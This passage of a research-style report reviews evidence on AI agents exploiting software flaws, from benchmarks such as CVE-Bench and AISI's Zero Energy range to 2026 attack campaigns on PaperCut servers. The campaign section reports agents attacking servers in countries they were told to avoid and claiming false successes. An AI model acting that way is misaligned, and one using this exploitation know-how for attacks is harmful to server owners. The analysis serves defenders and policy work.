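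The tests could also understate the danger, because they concentrate on mistakes in how programs handle memory, which are among the hardest to exploit. Many flaws in web software are simpler. For example, triggering the Apache file-reading flaw was enough to read the files. Such flaws require little of the difficult work that defeated most models, so weaker, cheaper models might be able to exploit them. Finding out would require tests on running web services.

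Xiao and colleagues also say that exploiting fixes no longer requires specialised expertise. Their results support this claim less well than their claim about cost. Specialists chose the flaws, prepared matching copies of the software from before and after each fix, and built the system that checked whether an exploit worked. An amateur would have to do some of this work or get a model to do it, which the study did not test. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

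### Why slow patching makes the results worse

Xiao and colleagues chose Firefox partly because it is close to the best case for defenders, since it downloads updates automatically and needs only a restart to install them. Still, the typical fix in their test was visible in Firefox's public source code for 19 days before users received it. Mythos Preview took less than an hour to turn a fix into its first exploit, and the Firefox release containing that fix came out 18 days after the fix became public. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has since switched from monthly to roughly weekly small updates.

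Windows computers in a well-run company take longer to patch. Under Microsoft's automatic patching service, an update takes about seven days to reach 90% of machines, and those that have not restarted must do so on day 11. Xiao and colleagues argue that if these computers are patched too slowly, medical devices, industrial equipment and anything else with fixed maintenance periods must be in more danger.

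The argument is convincing for an organisation that patches within a few weeks, because it used to finish before most attackers had an exploit. It applies less to a server that nobody has patched for three years. An expert who needed a month to write an exploit had plenty of time to attack that server, so an agent's ability to write one in an hour doesn't help the attacker. If the scarcity of experts protected such a server, the prices in these tests matter more to its owner than the speeds, because a few hundred or a few thousand dollars might buy an exploit that no expert would have spent a month on.

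Some owners cannot install a fix even when it is public. Pu and colleagues explain that Linux developers repair the main version of the kernel first, and distributors then have to carry the repair over to the versions people use. This often takes dozens of days, and an overlooked fix can take more than half a year. In the meantime, anyone, including an attacker with an AI agent, can study the repair.

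A server at end of life can be in this position permanently if its software shares faulty code with a version that still gets fixes. The attacker may still need to adapt the exploit to the old version. Wang and colleagues found this to be a particular problem with kernels, where a change of version or settings can require a new approach. Adapting exploits for a small group of old servers was rarely worth an expert's effort. An agent could do more of that work, although none of these tests measured how often it would succeed on software that old.

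## How well do AI agents attack running web services?

Attackers usually get into an internet-facing server through a flaw in its web software, and few of these flaws involve memory. One kind is path traversal, as in the Apache case. Command injection lets a visitor hide an instruction in ordinary input and have the server run it, and SQL injection does the same to the database behind a website. Missing authentication lets anyone use administrator functions, such as deleting data, without logging in. The memory protections that stopped most of the exploits in ExploitGym don't protect against flaws like these. But the attacker has to work through a live website with its own pages, accounts and settings, which tests on browsers and kernels don't involve.

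### GPT-4 and 15 known flaws

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, April 2024) tested an agent running OpenAI's GPT-4 on 15 publicly known flaws reproduced on isolated machines. Most were in web applications, including add-ons for WordPress, a program that runs many websites. Given the public description of each flaw and up to five attempts, the agent exploited 13 of 15 (87%). The older GPT-3.5, eight open-weight models and two standard security scanners exploited none, although the scanners could not examine some of the software at all.

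Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one flaw (7%). It identified the right flaw in five cases but exploited just one of them, so the descriptions probably helped it exploit flaws as well as find them. This weakness does little to protect an unpatched server, because the descriptions of its known flaws are public.

Fifteen flaws are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Even for a random sample, 13 successes would be consistent with a true rate from about 60% to 98%. This sample was not random, because Fang and colleagues included only flaws in open-source software that they could reproduce. The 87% success rate also depends on allowing five attempts, as a single attempt succeeded 40% of the time. Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, rejected the study's conclusions and noted that the set was small and consisted mostly of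 common kinds of web flaw.

The agent could search the web, so it may have found published instructions for exploiting the flaws. Its success is less likely to have come from GPT-4's training data, which ended before 11 of the flaws became public. The agent still exploited nine of those 11.

The study did show that a commercial model could sometimes carry out such an attack unaided. Fang and colleagues estimated the cost at $8.80 per successful exploit, including failed attempts, compared with $25 for a human expert who spends only half an hour on each flaw.

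### From 13% to 90% on CVE-Bench

Agents in 2024 had more trouble when they had to find the flaw themselves. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues found that a single agent struggled to explore many possible flaws and to plan far ahead, but that teams of agents could exploit some real flaws without being given a description of them.

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test from much the same group. It includes 40 flaws in free web software, all rated critical and published in May and June 2024. The agents attacked working copies of the applications, and an attempt succeeded if it did any of eight kinds of harm, such as reading secret files, changing the database, logging in as the administrator or making the site stop responding. The researchers took 5 to 24 hours per flaw to set up the software and reproduce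 the exploit, which suggests the earlier half-hour estimate was too low.

The first agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, did badly. In their introduction, Zhu and colleagues put the best result at 13% within five attempts, with the flaw's description, but their detailed results give 13% without a description and 25% with one. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later paper that uses the same test, lists 10% and 12.5%, which supports the lower figures. One agent did better without descriptions because it sometimes found an easier flaw in the same application.

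Scores have since risen sharply. *CyberEvolver* lists a score of 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. When OpenAI tested its GPT-5.6 models in July, they did slightly better than their predecessors. The models had neither a description of the flaw nor the source code, so they had to probe the application from outside. OpenAI also scored single attempts, so the models could not make up for unreliability by trying five times.

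The recent scores may overstate the models' ability. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks, and its experts consider the flaws relatively straightforward. Auditors later found problems with how the original version of CVE-Bench judged success, and OpenAI kept using that version after a corrected one was available. Models released in 2026 may also have been trained on text about flaws published in 2024. But the same faulty scoring also helped the 2025 agents, so it is unlikely to explain most of the rise from about 13% to 90% in eleven months.

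### Hundreds of flaws for a few dollars each

*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) covers a much larger set of flaws, 841 published between June 2024 and May 2025. For each one, a system called CVE-Genie rebuilt the vulnerable software and tried to produce an exploit that passed an automatic check. It succeeded with 428 (51%), at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. The paper compares this with an earlier project in which security experts spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 Linux flaws, or about ten hours each.

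CVE-Genie had the source code and any available fixes and published advisories, some of which included a proof of concept. An attacker could collect the same material for most open-source software. But CVE-Genie also chose the software's version and configuration, whereas an attacker has to work with whatever the owner has set up. Some of the flaws were in libraries (code that other programs use) rather than in complete web services.

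*FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026) tested an AI system on 603 of the same flaws. For each flaw, the system wrote a small web application around the vulnerable software, rather than rebuilding the original application, and then attacked it. It triggered the flaw in 409 cases (68%), at $1.50 per flaw. Triggering was the lowest of three levels of success, well short of taking over the machine, and the system had designed the applications to be exploitable. The 68% is therefore weak evidence of how many real servers an attacker could take over.

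Shaikh also found that the success rate was about the same for flaws with high and low scores from EPSS, the model that predicts attacks. If this also holds on real servers, attackers have ignored many flaws for reasons other than difficulty, and owners cannot assume that a flaw with a low score is hard to exploit.

### Libraries and complete services

Agents did much worse when they had to get a complete web service running first. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 80 flaws in small open-source web projects. Each agent received the source code and a description of the flaw, and had to set up the software, locate the flaw and demonstrate an exploit. The best combination of agent and model completed 22.5% of the tasks within three tries.

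The table breaks down that combination's results. The first three percentages come from separate tests of each stage, in which the researchers supplied the correct results of the earlier stages. The last column covers the whole task.

| Type of flaw | Number of flaws | Software set up | Exploit code ran | Flaw triggered | Whole task, within three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype pollution (altering objects shared across a JavaScript program) | 8 | 75% | 88% | 50% | 63% |
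| Cross-site request forgery (misusing a logged-in visitor's browser) | 5 | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Path traversal | 11 | 45% | 82% | 27% | 36% |
| Cross-site scripting (planting a script in a web page) | 19 | 21% | 79% | 11% | 16% |
| Server-side request forgery (making the server contact another machine) | 13 | 15% | 77% | 8% | 15% |
| Remote code execution | 12 | 8% | 67% | 8% | 8% |
| SQL injection | 12 | 8% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
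| All | 80 | 29% | 70% | 18% | 23% |

Prototype pollution was the only type of flaw in the study that affected libraries, which the agent could test just by installing them and their dependencies. The other flaws were in services, which could need a database, several connected programs and a user account. Cross-site request forgery was an exception among the service flaws, with a high success rate, but the study included only five such flaws, and the attack needs a logged-in victim.

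For the owner of an old server, the most relevant results are for path traversal, where the agent completed 4 of 11 tasks, and remote code execution, where it completed 1 of 12. Among programming languages, the success rate was highest (38.9%) for sites written in PHP, which many outdated websites use. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to the amount of published research on attacking PHP, which models can learn from.

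Testing libraries for flaws has become very cheap. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (Ni, Christodorescu and Jia, 2026) describes a system that searches Node.js libraries, called packages, for flaws and writes exploits for those it finds. Given only the source code, it produced valid exploits for 433 of 517 packages with known flaws (84%). Searching a package for a path traversal flaw cost an average of 5.1 cents.

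Memorization explains little of this result. After Ni and colleagues renamed the variables and removed the comments in 143 of the packages, the system produced valid exploits for 107 of them, compared with 108 before the changes. It also exploited 94% of a private set of 259 packages with no public exploits.

Newly released packages, for which Ni and colleagues had no record of known flaws, were harder to exploit. The system produced apparently working exploits for 37 of the 65 that contained code patterns associated with path traversal, but the researchers confirmed only six on inspection. Their rules for a valid exploit were strict, so they may have rejected some real flaws. At the average price, the six would have cost about 55 cents each, although new packages tend to be larger and larger ones cost more to examine.

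To break into a server with a valid exploit for a package, an attacker also needs a website that passes a visitor's input to the faulty function. The exploits in these tests could call that function directly.

### Which obstacles would protect a real server?

Many of the failed attempts involved setting up the software, which a real attacker could skip. Liu and colleagues' agents managed this in at most 39% of cases, and according to Shaikh, setup problems caused 110 of CVE-Genie's failures. On a live server, the owner has already installed the database and everything else the application needs. The difficulty of setup protects the owner only in that an attacker who cannot build a private copy has nowhere to practise, and may have to make mistakes on the live server, where somebody might notice.

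Failures such as the 0% for SQL injection can be misleading, because an agent may be able to trigger a flaw but unable to log in and reach it. In a separate experiment on 12 SQL injection flaws, Liu and colleagues gave the agents proof of a valid login, and the best agent triggered 67% of the flaws. It triggered 50% when it had to log in by itself, and only 8% when it had no information about logging in.

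A login can protect a real server in the same way, provided that the flaw is behind it and the attacker can't guess or steal a password. But it doesn't help if the software fails to require it. One flaw in CVE-Bench, for example, let people without an account change or delete data on WordPress sites that offer online courses. The login experiment may also overstate the protection, because Liu and colleagues did not let the agents use a browser, and a real attacker's agent could use one.

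It is unclear how far newer models have overcome this obstacle. Zhu and colleagues gave the administrator accounts in CVE-Bench random passwords and prohibited guessing, so the 90% score did not depend on weak passwords. But many critical flaws can be exploited without an account, so a model could score well on CVE-Bench without being good at getting past logins.

The server's settings are a more dependable obstacle, although the owner may not know that they protect it. Researchers generally test flaws they have reproduced, in a configuration where the attack can work. Zhu and colleagues excluded every flaw they could not reproduce. On a real server, the settings may block the attack, as many did in the Apache case. A more capable model can't exploit a flaw that the settings make unreachable, but it can look for another one, which is how an agent in CVE-Bench sometimes succeeded.

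Limits on time and money also lowered the scores. They ended 198 of CVE-Genie's 413 failed attempts. Liu and colleagues allowed an hour and $5 for each complete attempt, and Zhu and colleagues stopped their agents after 30 steps. An attacker who cares about a particular server can spend much more. OpenAI reports that when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-5.5, performance kept improving up to the institute's spending limits. Newer models can also do more within the same limit, since OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra needs to process significantly less text than GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone attacking thousands of small servers would still have to limit spending on each, so spending limits may protect servers of little value.

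Agents also mistook exploit code that ran for a working exploit. With the best combination that Liu and colleagues tested, the exploit code ran for 70% of the flaws but triggered only 18% of them. Some of the invalid exploits that Ni and colleagues found would not have harmed a real server because they replaced missing parts of the system with stand-ins or used internal functions that no outsider could reach.

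An attacker would often discover the mistake quickly, though, because the server would not return the expected file or run the command, and the agent could then try something else. CVE-Bench checks for effects on the running application, such as changed data, so code that merely runs should not count as a success. The high scores of 2026 suggest that newer models make this mistake less often, at least when they can see how the application responds.

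Agents also had trouble finding the right target. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026) reports that agents that could exploit a flaw on an isolated machine often failed when the researchers mixed vulnerable machines with sound ones. Some agents could not tell them apart, and others got stuck investigating a machine with no flaw to exploit. Ordinary scanning software can do part of this sorting for an attacker, so the weakness protects a server less than the test results suggest.

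In the same study, no model succeeded against any of the defended targets. A neglected server may have few defences and nobody watching it, in which case this result doesn't apply. The study also predates GPT-5.5 and later models.

The newer models are much better at exploring a network and persisting through a long attack. In OpenAI's own simulated networks, the share of scenarios completed rose from 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex to 93% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI credits the latest improvement to GPT-5.5's persistence. The UK AI Security Institute tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in seven.

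The institute builds its simulated networks around weaknesses common in working systems, including unpatched software and reused passwords. But the networks are smaller and simpler than a real company's and have no active defenders. The attacker also starts with access to the network, so these results, like those of the kernel tests, mostly concern the damage an attacker can do after a break-in.

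Most of the web-service flaws in these tests became public in 2024 or 2025, and almost all were in open-source software that researchers could still install. An old server may instead run a ten-year-old version or a commercial product such as Exchange. Such software could be harder for an agent to attack because the agent can't easily get a copy to study, even though more of the software's flaws may be public.

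## Can AI find unknown flaws in software that no longer gets fixes?

Most of the tests described so far used flaws that had already been reported, but old software also contains flaws that nobody has noticed. While the software is supported, finding one usually makes users safer eventually, because the finder can report it and the maker can fix it. After support ends, no fix comes, and the flaw stays open for as long as the server runs.

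New discoveries matter most for a server whose owner kept it up to date until support ended. An Exchange 2019 server with every update up to October 2026, including the paid ones, has all the fixes that Microsoft released for it. If somebody later finds another flaw in its code, the owner cannot patch it. A server that nobody has updated for seven years already has so many known flaws that an attacker has little reason to look for another.

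### When only the newer version gets the fix

Sometimes the old version shares a flaw that has been fixed in the supported version, so an attacker can use the published fix to find it instead of searching the old code.

Software makers sometimes fix versions they no longer support. *Exploited & Unpatchable* (2026), a list from a small site that tracks support dates, collects flaws from CISA's KEV catalogue that the maker fixed only in supported versions. It had 23 entries in September 2026. The site checked about 98 candidates against the makers' own notices and rejected roughly 88% of them, most often because the maker had quietly fixed the old version too. But attackers were already using these flaws, so the makers had an unusually good reason to fix them. Owners also have to hear about a quiet fix before they can install it.

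Fixing flaws without announcing them can also leave people exposed. In 2020 and 2021 the security company Forescout ran Project Memoria, a study of TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets a device communicate over a network. Some of this code is nearly 30 years old and still in development. SecurityWeek reported that its developers kept releasing fixes, but these often never reached the devices, largely because the flaws were not given CVE identifiers. Companies that had built the code into their products did not know there was anything to install. An attacker can spot the change without a CVE by comparing two versions of the code, and language models have made that comparison much easier.

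### Flaws that people missed for decades

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company also started Project Glasswing, which gave a limited group of companies and open-source developers early access to the model so that important software could be repaired before similar models became widely available.

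*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and an attacker could use it to crash machines over the network. The search that found it took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

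Another flaw was in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service uses. Researchers had tested it for years by feeding it millions of random files. A coding mistake from 2003 became a vulnerability after a change in 2010. Mythos Preview found this flaw and several others in a few hundred runs, for about $10,000. Carlini and colleagues think the 2010 vulnerability would be hard to exploit.

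The most worrying flaw for server owners was in the FreeBSD operating system's network file-sharing service. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit for it that gave an attacker without an account full control of the machine. The flaw was 17 years old, according to daily.dev, a news site for programmers. It threatens only machines that run the service, and many owners do not open that service to the whole internet.

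For old servers, the age of these flaws matters more than their number. The Apache flaw of 2021 was weeks old, so servers running earlier versions did not have it. Judging from the history of the code, a flaw that has been in a program for 17 years is probably in most versions from those years, including unsupported ones. There are exceptions, such as a 2009 copy of FFmpeg, which contains the original mistake but not the vulnerability. Still, the fact that many people have used and inspected old code is now a weaker reason for owners to trust it.

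Anthropic's total is harder to check than these examples. Software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws by April, so Anthropic could describe only a few. It hired security specialists to review the reports, and in 89% of 198 cases they gave exactly the same severity rating as the model. Anthropic sent them the flaws that seemed most severe, so the agreement may be weaker for the rest. Even a flaw rated highly severe may not be exploitable.

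In a routine test on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes of the less serious kinds but gained full control of only ten programs, all of which had the latest fixes. The earlier models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 gained full control of none. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to look for a flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning, according to Carlini and colleagues, who do not say how often such attempts failed.

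### Searching neglected code on a small budget

Anthropic used a model that few people had, and tested it on some of the world's most closely examined programs. Much old server software is more obscure, and many attackers have weaker models. Two studies by Forescout come closer to those conditions.

In spring 2026, Forescout gave eight AI models an old version of OpenNDS, a program that routers and Wi-Fi access points use to show visitors a login page. Forescout's researchers had already found flaws in it by hand, and they removed several of the easier ones. Each model had five attempts to find a flaw that would let an attacker run programs on the device.

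Opus 4.6 succeeded in three attempts. One flaw it found was new to Forescout's researchers and affected every version of OpenNDS. Gemini 3 Pro and the open-weight model DeepSeek v3.2 each succeeded once, with a flaw that Forescout already knew about. The other five models failed, and four of them reported only flaws that did not exist or that nobody could exploit. With more specialised tools, Forescout raised the number of new flaws to four.

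For the second study, Forescout built a search system around generally available Claude models. *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the system searched ten TCP/IP stacks, some of them without access to the source code. The researchers confirmed 99 flaws, 66 of them previously unknown. Using the models cost between $1,200 and $2,300 in total, or about $12 to $23 per confirmed flaw.

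Geller (2026), in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, reports Forescout's comparison of 90 hours with AI against an estimated nine months without it. The comparison somewhat favors AI because it leaves out the time needed to build the system, which drew on Forescout's years of research into this kind of software. Forescout's earlier work had also included seven of the ten stacks.

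About 80 of the 90 hours went into validating the system's 312 distinct candidates, of which the researchers confirmed fewer than a third. An attacker would have to do similar sorting, but could stop at the first flaw that worked if one was enough.

These flaws are the most direct evidence about unsupported products. Pogorelec reports that they affect discontinued devices with no maker left to patch them. The same code runs in industrial, medical and network equipment, and Siemens has identified affected controllers for building systems. None of these is a web or mail server, though, and a flaw in a networking component does not always let an attacker take over the product that contains it.

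The models cost about $120 to $230 per stack, not counting expert labour. Experts may have ignored old server software only because their time was expensive, so if it is as easy to search as these stacks, its obscurity is poor protection. Neither study tested this on an end-of-life web or mail server, and an attacker may be unable to get a copy of an old commercial product.

### More flaws than makers can fix

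Even supported software is accumulating unfixed flaws. By April, makers had fixed few of the flaws Mythos Preview had found. According to Carlini and colleagues, this was partly because specialists had to check reports before Anthropic sent them, to avoid flooding maintainers with work. Many makers may therefore not yet have known about the flaws in their own programs.

Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, are under particular pressure. In *There's only so much code*, an article from Cisco's security research unit Talos, Dontje (2026) says that reports are flooding open-source projects, while larger companies can cope for now.

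Researchers usually give a software maker limited time to respond before they publish a flaw. Anthropic promised to release its documents on certain flaws no later than 135 days after reporting them. Such a deadline pressures makers that can respond. Publishing a flaw in a program that no one maintains alerts both users and attackers, and no fix follows.

Microsoft can respond, and it now releases far more fixes than it used to. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (May 2026) announced that the company's own AI system had helped researchers find 16 new flaws in Windows networking and login code, including four critical ones that allowed remote code execution. According to Dontje, Microsoft had averaged about 100 fixes a month before June. It released 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Dontje attributes the rise to AI models searching decades-old code in widely used products.

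The totals exaggerate the danger. Hinton (2026) points out in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that of October's 1,415 flaws, only 85 were rated critical and attackers had already used just one. Wilson (2026) argues in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little* that the number of fixes is a misleading measure because some flaws are much easier to exploit than others.

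Even if attackers could use only a small share of the fixed flaws, that could be enough to endanger an old Microsoft server. If 1% of October's 1,415 fixes revealed a flaw that the old version shared and that a stranger could exploit over the internet, that month alone would have added 14. The real share could be far lower, since the fixes cover many products that a given server does not run. But an owner without support can't easily tell which fixes apply.

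### The Zero Energy test

Finding a flaw in a copy of a program is easier than finding a way through a working network, where many systems and defences interact. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the harder task on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). No model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until Mythos Preview did so in April.

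*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test in which AI models started with a network connection but no account on the network's Windows systems. Their goal was to gain administrator control of the section used for research, and they received no further guidance. They ran experiments, built or repaired their own tools and devised new techniques, which AISI had not seen in its earlier test networks.

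| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

Several conditions made the task easier than attacking a well-run company. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI was responding to the attack. One group of Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The systems lacked fixes released from September onwards, so the models may have relied on flaws that an up-to-date network would no longer have.

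The models also had more access than AISI intended, because a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well a model can break in through an internet-facing server, but much better evidence of what it could do after getting in through an old one.

Zero Energy had no buildup of old systems either, so any conclusion about them is an inference. A neglected network should usually be easier to attack than a hardened one, because it has known flaws as well as unknown ones and fewer defences. A company with an old server and few internal barriers could therefore plausibly fare worse than Zero Energy did. But a model that is good at attacking modern Windows networks may have little information about a discontinued product. AISI also measured whether the models reached their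 goal, not how many unknown flaws they found.

NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) states that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations", including those without hardened networks.

### Will the flaws run out?

Dontje expects the surge in discoveries to level off and then decline. In Dontje's view, AI is working through a backlog of mistakes that programmers made over decades. Fewer will be left to find once software makers have fixed those and developers use AI to check new code before release. Dontje thinks earlier surges, which followed the discovery of new kinds of flaw, may support this.

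Carlini and colleagues make a similar prediction based on the history of fuzzing, the automatic testing of programs with random input. People worried that fuzzing would help attackers find flaws faster, and it did, but it also became an essential tool for defenders. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to help defenders more in the long run, after a transition that may be "tumultuous". Both predictions come from companies with a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells access to its models and the Talos article recommends Cisco's security products.

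Some findings suggest the backlog could last a long time. Mythos Preview found serious mistakes in FFmpeg even after years of fuzzing and expert review. Forescout's system found 66 new flaws in ten stacks. The company's experts had already studied seven of those stacks, although most of the new flaws may have been in the other three. If each stronger model finds mistakes that the previous one missed, the number of flaws that AI can find may grow even while makers are fixing them. New code also introduces flaws. The Apache flaw came from a change to a working program, and the first fix for it was incomplete.

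The disagreement therefore depends on whether makers can remove flaws faster than new code introduces them and better models find more. Makers had fixed only a tiny share of Mythos Preview's finds by April, but this is weak evidence because it covers only about the first month of testing. Microsoft's monthly totals may eventually provide better evidence. If they fell while stronger models kept searching the same code, that would support Dontje's prediction.

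Abandoned software would not benefit even if Dontje is right. Suppose an old and a new version of a server program share 100 flaws, and AI finds 80 of them, which the maker fixes only in the new version. An attacker studying the new version has 20 left to find, probably the hardest ones. The old version still has all 100, and the attacker can use the fixes to locate 80 of them. Real versions differ more than this, and makers sometimes quietly fix the old one, so the difference would usually be smaller. But attackers can still learn more about the old version as the maker fixes more flaws in the new one.

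Some abandoned products have no supported successor, so attackers can't learn about their flaws from a successor's fixes and have to search the code directly. Talos expects AI to keep finding flaws of this kind. *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities* (Lee, 2026) describes some of them as "effectively impossible" to patch. Attackers may still ignore a product with few remaining users, because even an inexpensive search has to earn back its cost. Attackers who did find a flaw would have no reason to report it, so it would be missing from counts of reported flaws and would probably become public only through a break-in.

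## What have attackers done to real servers with AI?

Researchers ran the tests described so far on machines they had set up for the purpose. In 2026, security companies also caught criminals and spies using AI agents to attack servers on the open internet. Several of these attackers had left their own servers exposed, so anyone who found those servers could read the attackers' target lists, programs and logs. Some attackers tried to exploit flaws that a software maker had announced only days before, while others tried flaws that makers had fixed months or years earlier, which only neglected servers should still have.

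### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut, the print-management program that a ransomware gang used to break into schools in 2023, turned out to have two more serious flaws in August 2026. Together they let a stranger run programs on a PaperCut server over the internet. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that attackers were already using them as zero-days in late August. PaperCut published its warning on 27 August. Four days later, an attacker who probably speaks Russian set out to build an exploit with the help of AI.

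GreyNoise, a security company that lures attackers to its own sensors, had been following one of this attacker's internet addresses since early July. Its timeline of the campaign starts at 14:45 UTC on 31 August, when the attacker's workspace was empty. Within two hours, the attacker was building a private network with a vulnerable PaperCut server to practise on. At 18:40, the attacker broke into a real server in Australia, and by 21:00 controlled that server's whole network.

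AI agents launched the main attack the next morning. It reached 11 organisations in the first 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the end of 2 September, the attacker had broken into at least 440 PaperCut servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Nearly half of the servers were in education, probably because so many PaperCut customers work in that sector.

Schools had a few weeks between PaperCut's fix and the first attacks in 2023, but little more than a weekend in 2026. AI may not fully explain the shorter gap, because someone had exploited the 2026 flaws before PaperCut announced them.

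PaperCut normally runs with the highest rights on a Windows machine, so an attacker who takes over the program also controls the machine. Full control of the network, meaning administrator rights over the organisation's Windows computers and accounts, is more valuable to an attacker. GreyNoise recorded how far the attacker got on each server.

| How far the attacker got | All servers | Servers in education |
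|---|---|---|
| Broke in | 440 | 204 |
| Collected login details | 280 | 129 |
| Collected secrets from Windows or the network | 147 | 67 |
| Gained full control of the network | 12 | 7 |

The attacker therefore gained full control at about 3% of the victims. But GreyNoise's count stops at its last observation, and the attacker had left many victims alone for days at a time. Where the attacker gained full control, it took between 5 and 144 minutes. Some of those victims had never installed Windows fixes from 2021, which made the attacker's work easier. The count of 12 is a poor guide to how many networks could have withstood a determined intruder.

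A Cloudflare web application firewall stopped the attack on at least one server that appeared vulnerable. GreyNoise doesn't know whether the attacker meant to steal data, demand ransoms or sell the access. It worked with incident-response companies to warn the victims.

### How much of it did AI do?

The agents used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download. The agents ran in Codex, OpenAI's program for operating coding agents, but did not use OpenAI's models, so the safeguards built into those models did not apply.

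Open-weight models had done badly in most of the tests of memory flaws. The PaperCut flaws were of a different kind, which attackers could exploit without getting past memory protections. The campaign supports the suspicion that weaker, cheaper models are good enough for many flaws in web software.

A second security company, Blackpoint Cyber, found the same campaign while stopping an attack on a PaperCut server. *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes how the company traced the attack to a machine where the whole project was exposed. Some of the notes there read as if written by an assistant working for a user. One mentioned material "requested by user", and another recorded that the user had interrupted a long scan. The notes listed what had worked, what had failed and what to try next, so a later session could continue where the last one had stopped.

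Ordinary software carried out the mass attack. It could handle 200 servers at once and retry the failures up to 100 times. Blackpoint thinks the AI did what such software can't do by itself, such as figuring out why an attempt had failed, changing the code and deciding which servers were worth another try. After one fix, the attacker completed the attack on eight more servers. When security software on some machines blocked the attacker's programs, the notes listed the problem and other approaches.

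The AI also made mistakes. One of its checks reported success before a break-in had happened, much as agents in the laboratory assumed an exploit worked because its code ran. A later change to the code undid an earlier fix. About 20 of the 440 servers were in countries on the attacker's list of 28 to avoid. GreyNoise isn't sure why, but treats it as an example of agents straying from their instructions.

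A person was involved throughout. The agent asked for permission to continue at least once on the first afternoon, and the user interrupted it and gave it new tasks. Blackpoint concludes that the campaign "is not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation". The files do not show a model discovering a zero-day, choosing hundreds of targets and breaking into them on its own.

It is also unclear how much of the exploit the AI worked out itself. Early on, the attacker searched the internet for published exploits, and later added a public one when their own proved unreliable. According to Riley, security researchers had used language models to produce working exploits within a day of the announcement. This attacker started four days after the announcement, so a faster one could have left owners even less time.

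The files also allow a rough estimate of the success rate. On 1 September, the attacker's software targeted 517 servers, and 291 failures are listed by cause in a note from the same day. If all 291 were among the 517, the other 226 attempts succeeded, or 44%. That fits GreyNoise's count of just over 223 break-ins by the end of the day. The failures include 60 servers on which the attacker's code ran but the next step failed. Counting those as break-ins would raise the rate to 55%.

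The attacker had already filtered the targets, so these 517 were not typical PaperCut servers. The longest list contained 4,107 addresses, and 440 break-ins would be about 11% of those. Some of the addresses may not have run PaperCut, and some owners had probably installed the fix.

### Patches turned into exploits automatically

In the PaperCut campaign, a person picked the flaw and set the agents to work on it. Google's threat intelligence group has since found a system meant to do this continuously, for one patch after another. The group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described it on 16 November 2026.

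The system was on another exposed server and was connected to several language models, some of them leading commercial models and others running on the attacker's own machines. According to Riley, it compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch announcement, drafts an exploit when it finds a likely flaw, and runs it automatically. Its settings include a comment in Russian with an instruction to enter access keys "right here, not in the chat". This sounds like something a chatbot would write to its user, so AI may have helped build the system as well.

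The same server held data stolen from victims. The attacker seemed most interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education. The server also held programs for guessing passwords, keeping access to websites and removing rival attackers' access. The stolen data could therefore have come from guessed passwords rather than from exploits written by AI. Riley's account includes no count of successful exploits and no figure for how quickly the system produced them.

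The find shows that somebody built such a system and connected it to real models. Two months earlier, Google had said that it had not seen attackers use fully autonomous systems of this kind against real targets. It is much less certain how well this system worked, but Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which also promotes the company's own AI defences, says that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived".

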